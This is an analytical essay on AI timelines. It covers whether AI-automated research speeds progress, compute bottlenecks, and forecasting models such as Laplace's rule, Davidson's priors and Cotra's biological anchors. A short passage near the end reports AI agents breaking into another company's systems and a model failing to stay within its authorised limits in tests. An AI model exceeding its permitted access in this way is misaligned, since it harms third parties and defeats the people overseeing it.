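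The present list is more stable than the complaint implies. Second Thoughts named long-term memory in late 2024, the AAAI panel named planning and continual learning a few months later, and Bouchard and Patel named continual learning again in 2025. Continual learning remains unsolved in 2026, while reasoning is mostly no longer cited as an obstacle. A fair test of continual learning would put an AI system in an ordinary office job for six months, during which it could retrain itself but its maker could not retrain it, and measure whether it improved between the first month and the last by as much as a new employee does.

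## Whether AI that does AI research removes the bottleneck

Past obstacles are evidence of how long problems last when people do the research, but if AI systems took over the work, a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once. I. J. Good, whose early forecasts failed, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would follow.

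An AI system that does AI research could find a better algorithm, which would make the next system more capable on the same chips and able to find further improvements. Each improvement leaves harder ones to find, so progress speeds up only if the new system's extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that it could. Even without such acceleration, the research bottleneck argument would lose force if AI halved the time researchers need to find a way for models to keep learning after release, or whatever other idea is missing.

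The researchers who gave the 2061 date do not seem to have counted on help from AI that does AI research. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job. The estimated wait for a 50% chance of this was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, which gives dates between 2096 and 2140.

Taken literally, these answers contradict the main forecast, since machines that can do every task by 2061 can also do AI research by then. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected their own job to be automated five years after all jobs had been. People may think of more difficulties when asked about work they know well. The respondents probably assumed that people would do most of the research until 2061. If AI systems can do much of it in the 2020s, that is a reason to move the forecast earlier, provided that researchers'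 labour is what limits progress.

### How much of the research AI systems do now

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside evidence. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic describes this as a doubling roughly every four months, although a 180-fold increase in two years is a doubling about every three months.

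The exact values are less certain than the direction of the trend. METR's revised table of January 2026 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes, a third less than Anthropic's figure, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a given horizon by only about six weeks.

A more serious problem is that METR is running out of tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its estimate of "at least" 16 hours for an early Mythos model mostly reflects the limit of the test. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed since then, and this measure cannot show which.

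In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

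Anthropic has published more numbers than any other company, and all of those below are self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Company records |
| Research staff's output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4 times | Median estimate of 130 employees |
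| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3-fold in May 2025; 52-fold in April 2026 | Company test with a fixed goal |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than the researcher had | 51% in November 2025; 64% in April 2026 | Judgement of another Claude model |
| AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August | Ratings by Claude models |

Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and it expects the true gain in output was somewhat below fourfold. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In a later METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*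 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

The 64% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and even a mediocre adviser would often have done better than the researcher. The rise from 51% is more informative than the 64% itself, because Anthropic chose the moments in the same way for every model.

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude models studied how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated each kind on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than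 90% of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, was at the "leads" level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

Despite these figures, in its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace. Both findings can be true. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with the rest, so the real gain may be larger, but the slowest remaining step always limits the total. At Anthropic that step has been human review of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

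Whether AI removes the research bottleneck depends largely on whether anyone can score the work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open AI safety problem about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

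Results are worse when experts judge a whole paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are independent evidence, unlike most of the company figures.

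### Why faster researchers may not mean faster research

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea for a better training method, and that takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, while the rest went into experiments and other training. If a company hired a million more researchers but bought no more chips, most of those researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

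How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, however much the other grows.

A standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, turns *σ* into a prediction. With equal weights on compute *K* and research labour *L*, the pace of progress is

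*Y* = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Suppose compute, labour and the pace of progress all equal 1 today, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of (½)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, which equals 2<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>. The ceiling is 2 times today's pace when *σ* is 0.5 (*ρ* = −1) and 16 times when *σ* is 0.8 (*ρ* = −0.25).

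| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if *σ* = 0.5 | Pace if *σ* = 0.8 | Pace if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity is 0.5, ten times as many researchers bring most of the possible gain in speed. If it is 0.8, progress can become more than ten times as fast, but only with ten thousand times the labour. Progress may also not sustain its maximum speed, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

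The weights matter almost as much as the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute and one third on staff. If the formula gives compute a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5.

### Estimates of the elasticity

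One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 5 with equal weights. Economy-wide estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings from just under 2 to about 100. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects these figures but argues that they are too low for AI research.

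Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that existing estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital apply to AI research. The estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also cover only increases in the number of workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input has become plentiful, and AI systems might do that within weeks. Forethought thinks the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

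Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can substitute compute for labor. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose while compute became much cheaper. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute. On this simple reading, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

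But the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, which have grown enormously. The price of one such experiment has therefore risen faster than wages, even though each calculation costs less. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. It cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would not speed up research.

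Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments each company can run, so the data could hardly show companies replacing experiments with staff, or the reverse. The estimate near zero may partly reflect that assumption, and they warn that it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

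The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments anyone can run at close to the largest scale has fallen for ten years. Algorithms have kept improving anyway. If large experiments had been essential, progress should have slowed.

People also disagree about how much compute the largest past advances needed. The post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that these advances needed large amounts and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. According to a reply on the same page, three of the most important, including the transformer design behind today's language models, began as tiny experiments. Each took about an hour on one modern chip, roughly one ten-millionth of the computing used to train a leading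 model. Both claims could be right if researchers can find an idea with little compute but cannot tell how valuable it is until they try it at scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without any more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress in algorithms then sustains its own acceleration if

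(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, based on how scores have risen with training compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

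A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score (6.5 × ln 2). The next ideas are then harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes twice the research effort. The threshold is the point at which the extra 4.5 points are just enough to double research effort with the same staff and chips, which holds the pace steady. If they more than double it, the pace accelerates.

So far, AI tools seem to add less research effort than is needed to hold the pace of progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Suppose that AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A doubling of efficiency would then add just under 50% to research effort, but holding the pace requires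 adding 100%. The companies have to make up the difference by hiring people and buying chips. AI would supply the full 100% only if the 16 points had made researchers about ten times as productive.

If the true gain was only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point corresponded to about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gain on tasks people do overstates the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research.

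Different assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 7%, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call the exercise very rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

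Ho and Whitfill reach a similar view from growth rates at OpenAI. They divide growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research inputs and get a return of about 0.96, just below 1, the level at which progress would sustain itself. Their estimates from counts of published papers are above 1, with wide margins of error. All of these estimates assume that compute for experiments grows along with the number of researchers. If compute stays fixed and has a weight of two thirds, each return falls to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

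Both calculations treat research ability as a single quantity, but AI may improve at only some kinds of research. Suppose that training a model has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needs any compute, training still uses half as much as before. Progress is rapid for a while, then stalls until AI starts to help with the other stage, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect the fastest gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and slower gains in designing new kinds of model.

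*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from reducing the share of research tasks that only people can do. In its model the tasks depend on one another, so more copies of an AI system cannot fully make up for the tasks that still need people. The model covers only part of the problem because it leaves out limits on compute for experiments.

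How much AI that does AI research would advance high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on which problems it solves. AI systems could become extremely good at tuning algorithms while progress on learning from experience, or on handling objects, stayed slow. Scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks would then rise even faster than they do now without bringing HLMI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover a far more data-efficient way of learning, one that updates a model's weights while people use it. That would remove two of the best-documented obstacles to HLMI, which are the amount of data that models need and their inability to keep learning during use.

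### What AI researchers expect

Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected AI to progress roughly from helping with code to doing research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route through many small improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, because a language model can produce any number of bad ones. A PhD student argued that the value of research lies in a few exceptional ideas, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to tell in advance which ideas will matter.

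Anthropic replies to this objection that ideas on the scale of the transformer come only years apart anyway, and that in between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks and fix it. This describes ordinary progress well, but if one of today's obstacles needs an idea on that scale, automating the routine work may shorten the wait only slightly. Anthropic accepts that a new design might be necessary but thinks a stall is unlikely.

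Interviewees named compute as a possible limit in 11 conversations and data in five. Some saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that money could solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Several proposed tracking the time horizon. One company researcher thought it might take "another five doublings" to reach 40-hour tasks. By spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon at 16 hours or more, less than two doublings from 40.

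Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts are weak evidence about researchers in general. The split between companies and universities is still useful because it matches what each group sees. Company staff told Field and colleagues that they had watched earlier objections fail repeatedly, while academics pointed to decades of unkept promises.

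Forecasts of the result also vary widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software would produce more than three years of progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. In METR's 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. These are three different events, and an AI system could become able to build its successor without the other two happening if compute for experiments ran short.

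### Chips, power, data and pauses

Limited supplies of chips and money can slow AI even if researchers solve every scientific problem. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, the share of all chips used by the largest training run would double roughly every two years, which cannot go on indefinitely. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 billion to about $1 trillion in five years.

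Higher revenue from more capable AI may pay for some of this, since it buys more chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their full model but leave it out of the 15% threshold, partly because factories and power stations take longer to build than software. Local opposition adds to the delay, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

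Data may also be a limit, but researchers disagree about how much. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in training data. If so, AI systems will speed up progress only as far as they can produce better data, which is easier in programming than in medicine.

80,000 Hours (2025) expects limits of this kind to appear by about 2030, possibly sooner. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not arrived by then, progress could slow considerably, even with automated research. Anyone who projects today's pace into the 2040s therefore assumes either that these limits will not slow progress or that better algorithms will make up for them.

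Companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again and would resume only with additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

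A general slowdown would matter more than a slowdown of a few weeks at one company. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for governments to regulate it, while President Trump rejected new rules.

The companies paused because their systems were capable enough to do damage, so critics cannot count these pauses as evidence that intelligence is harder to build than forecasters thought. Controlling such systems is an unsolved research problem, but it limits companies' willingness to build them rather than their ability to do so. A model that a company has trained but decided not to release can still count towards HLMI, which depends on feasibility. A long halt in training would delay HLMI, and the survey dates don't account for one because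 they assume that science continues undisrupted.

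## How many years unsolved problems add: models worked through with numbers

People who argue about research obstacles rarely say how many years an obstacle should add to a forecast. Working through simple models can turn the argument into dates and show which assumptions matter.

### Seventy years without success

The simplest model's only input is how long people have been trying to build a machine as intelligent as a person. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without success, though a minority say AGI already exists.

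The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then uses the fraction of successes, (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as the probability.

For AI, the record is 70 failures. With Laplace's two additions, it becomes one success in 72 attempts, so the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If next year also fails, the chance falls to 1/73, and so on. The chance of failing in all 34 years from 2027 to 2060 is

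71/72 × 72/73 × … × 104/105 = 71/105.

That leaves a 34/105 chance of success by 2060, or about 32%. The chance reaches 50% in 2097.

Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's rule, applied to AI, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds would have been unreasonable in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If it is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

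### Davidson's refinement

Tom Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, hearing only how much effort went into AI each year and that no one had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition leaves out physical work, so AGI is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

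His model has four inputs:

1. The start date, usually 1956.
2. What counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a 1% increase in total research effort.
3. The chance that the first attempt succeeds.
4. How quickly failures should lower that chance.

The third input matters most. Davidson looked for comparable projects and found that 11 major scientific and technological advances had taken a median of 75 years. Because these were all successes, he adjusted for projects that failed. He also considered how often inventions transform society and how long mathematicians take to resolve well-known conjectures (an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year). He chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He described all the comparisons as fairly weak evidence.

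For the fourth input, he mostly used the same setting as Laplace. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The table applies this formula from 2026, with *n* = 70.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by 2060 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 32% | 2097 |
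| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 17% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 8% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 3% | 3095 |

Seventy years without success lower Davidson's central estimate of the chance of developing AGI in a given year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because a long run of failure was already likely at those odds. Critics who conclude from this record that AGI must be far off are therefore relying mostly on a belief that it was extremely hard to begin with.

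Yarrow Bouchard's 2025 forecast gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years. This formula produces a figure that low only if the first-year chance is about 1 in 7,000. Someone with that view in 1956 would have expected AGI to take about 7,000 years. Davidson thinks a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. Bouchard can reply that the forecast is based on particular missing abilities, which the formula ignores, but then the argument depends almost entirely on those obstacles.

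### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tried measuring attempts by research effort. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done counts as an attempt. Based on the number of papers, he assumed the field grew 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This increases both past failures and future attempts, but the future attempts matter more, so the chance of AGI by 2036 roughly doubles, from 4% to 8%.

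In another version, each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run counts as an attempt, so a doubling counts as about 70. This raises the chance by 2036 to 15%. The result depends on how much companies spend. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. According to a comment on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, which was released in early 2025, more than ten years before that date.

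Davidson gave the three versions equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI before 2020 look likely. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. A forecasting team quoted by Hadshar gave the model's figure for 2060 as 13%. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

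These chances are much lower than the surveys', mainly because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of how far AI has come. A model that counts only effort and failure would give the same forecast whether today's best program could barely play draughts or win the Putnam. He meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence. It is still useful against the claim that no date is warranted, since even someone who refuses to judge progress can end up with about a one-in-eight chance by 2060.

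A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, calls the model useless because AI research has no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per attempt is unrealistic but argues that his results depend on the inputs, not the mathematical form. That is a fair defence of the form, but it makes the objection to the first-year chance more serious, because it is the input he had least evidence for.

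Another comment, on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that the same reasoning should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. If each had a fair chance of arriving within decades, we should expect a stream of transformative inventions. Davidson had already considered this problem, and it is one reason he kept the first-year chance below about 1 in 100.

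In his report, he also modelled AGI as requiring several separate achievements, adjusting the model so that the chance of success in the first hundred years stayed the same. Requiring more achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing several achievements makes success in the 1950s and 1960s much less likely, so more of the probability falls later, including in the years to 2036.

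This happens because the model includes no information about how many achievements remain, and in 2020 there could have been just one left. Saying that AGI has many parts therefore doesn't by itself justify a later date. A critic also has to show that several parts are still missing, or that having many parts makes AGI harder than the comparable projects were.

### From the brain's computing power to a date

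Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, based her forecast on when people would be able to afford enough computing power, rather than on the record of failure. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" was probably the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. It forecast transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra noted that this is less demanding than HLMI, because machines that only assist human workers could change the world that much.

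*Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, and his later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explain her method. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce that requirement each year as algorithms become more efficient.
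4. Project how much computing the largest training run could use each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Calculate the chance that the affordable amount has reached the required amount by each year.

The second step is the most speculative. Cotra took a weighted average of several biological comparisons. Davidson borrowed two comparisons of this kind. He estimated that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30, and he cited Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> for all the animal nervous systems in the history of evolution. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train GPT-3 in 2020.

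The uncertainty spans seventeen orders of magnitude, but Alexander found that the extremes roughly cancel. The date hardly changes if one keeps only the comparison he considers most plausible, which is to a human brain that can plan hours or days ahead.

Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that enough computing for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar. In 2020, Cotra's own median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reran the model with superforecasters' expectations for prices, budgets and efficiency but kept her estimate of the computing required. The chances fell to 3%, 20% and 61% for the same years.

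### The objection that ideas are missing

Cotra's model estimates when people could afford to train a powerful enough system, but the research bottleneck argument is that nobody may know how to build one by then. If the model's 46% chance for 2050 is right about computing, and the task also needs an idea with an independent 70% chance of being found by then, the combined chance is 0.46 × 0.7, or about 32%.

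Cotra considered this problem. She thought the model would give dates that were too early in the short term, when data, testing or regulation might hold AI back, and too late in the long term, because by 2075 someone would probably have found an entirely different route. For 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which error was larger. She also distinguished breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible from steady gains in efficiency. Reducing her 46% by the full 30% may therefore count the missing idea twice.

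The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought the model left out new ideas, but he concluded that its date was too late. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expected a change of method that no measure of efficiency could capture, much as no increase in spending would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. This argument works only if new ideas arrive reasonably often, which most critics deny. Even so, leaving new ideas out of a model can make its date too early or too late.

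### What happened to the assumptions

Several years of data now make it possible to check the third and fourth steps. Cotra was close on prices and budgets, and Alexander credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the cost of developing a model falls threefold each year. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000.

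Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements.

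Alexander says the target is about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond GPT-3. He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's later model.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup> | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
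| 10.7-fold (Alexander's figure, from Epoch AI data) | 12 | 2032 |

Changing a single growth rate can thus move the date by 18 years, even if the problem is just as hard. The actual models are more complicated. Davidson's later model, published in 2023, put full automation of the economy at around 2040. When Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, the date moved to late 2034. He then added his own estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved the date to 2028 in his central scenario and to 2030 on average across several scenarios. About half of the total change came from that estimate, which Crox says is hard to base on data, although Alexander credits the whole change to Epoch AI's numbers.

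More efficient algorithms come from research, so the largest known error in Cotra's model was to underestimate how many useful ideas researchers would have. This is evidence against critics who say that ideas arrive too slowly for the forecasts. But the efficiency figures measure only how much compute researchers need to reach a given level of performance on tasks that models can already do, so we can't tell from them whether the same kind of research will let models do tasks that none can do now.

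Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They also warn that nobody has independently validated the most influential of these models.

### Six obstacles and three ways to combine them

None of these models starts from a list of named obstacles, but it is easy to build one that does. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 2026, six unsolved research problems are all that remain before HLMI. Each takes ten years to solve on average, with the same chance of being solved in every year it remains open. The wait for each problem then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of solving it within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/10</sup>.

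The date depends on how the problems are related. If a single idea solves all six, the wait is the same as for one problem, and the chance of solving them all by 2060 is 1 − e<sup>−3.4</sup>, or 97%. If the problems are independent and researchers work on all of them at once, the date is when the last one is solved, and the chance is (1 − e<sup>−3.4</sup>)<sup>6</sup>, or 82%. If researchers can start on each problem only after solving the one before, the waits add up, and the chance is 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>(1 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *x*<sup>5</sup>/5!), where *x* = 3.4, or 13%.

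The table also covers research going twice as fast, so that each problem takes five years on average, and half as fast, so that each takes twenty. Each cell gives the year when the chance reaches 50%, and the chance by 2060.

| Relation between the problems | 10 years each | 5 years each | 20 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea solves all six | 2033; 97% | 2029; 99.9% | 2040; 82% |
| Independent, all at once | 2048; 82% | 2037; 99% | 2070; 30% |
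| Strictly one after another | 2083; 13% | 2054; 67% | 2139; 0.8% |

Two people could agree on a list of six unsolved problems and on how hard each one is, yet one could forecast that AI will surpass humans in 2033 and the other in 2083.

Faster research makes the most difference in the most pessimistic case. Doubling the speed brings the date forward by about 28 years if the problems come one after another, but by less than four years if one idea solves everything. So people who expect a long series of obstacles have the most reason to care whether AI systems can speed up research, and on which problems.

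The real situation is probably a mixture of these models. If one advance solved three of the six problems, as better generalization might, the six would count as four independent problems, and the 50% year for parallel work would move from 2048 to 2044. Companies and universities already work on all six at once, which counts against a strict sequence. But researchers find some problems only after solving earlier ones, as the developers of driverless cars did, and those would go at the end of the list.

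One very hard problem can matter more than the number of problems. Suppose that five of the six problems take ten years each on average, the sixth takes fifty, and work on all six again runs in parallel. The 50% year moves from 2048 to 2066, and the chance of solving all six by 2060 falls from 82% to 42%. The 50% year for the hardest problem alone would be 2061, so the other five add only about five years. A critic would make a stronger case by showing that one problem is exceptionally hard than by naming five more of ordinary difficulty.

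The average of ten years has no firm basis. The first ARC puzzles went unsolved for about five years after François Chollet published them, while researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years. If an obstacle had the same chance of being solved each year as the mathematical conjectures in Davidson's comparison, 1 in 170, it would have only about an 18% chance of being solved by 2060. Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his comparisons, partly because AI research is so different from pure mathematics. The model also assumes that a problem open for 37 years is no harder than a new one, whereas Laplace's rule treats every year of failure as a reason to expect a longer wait.

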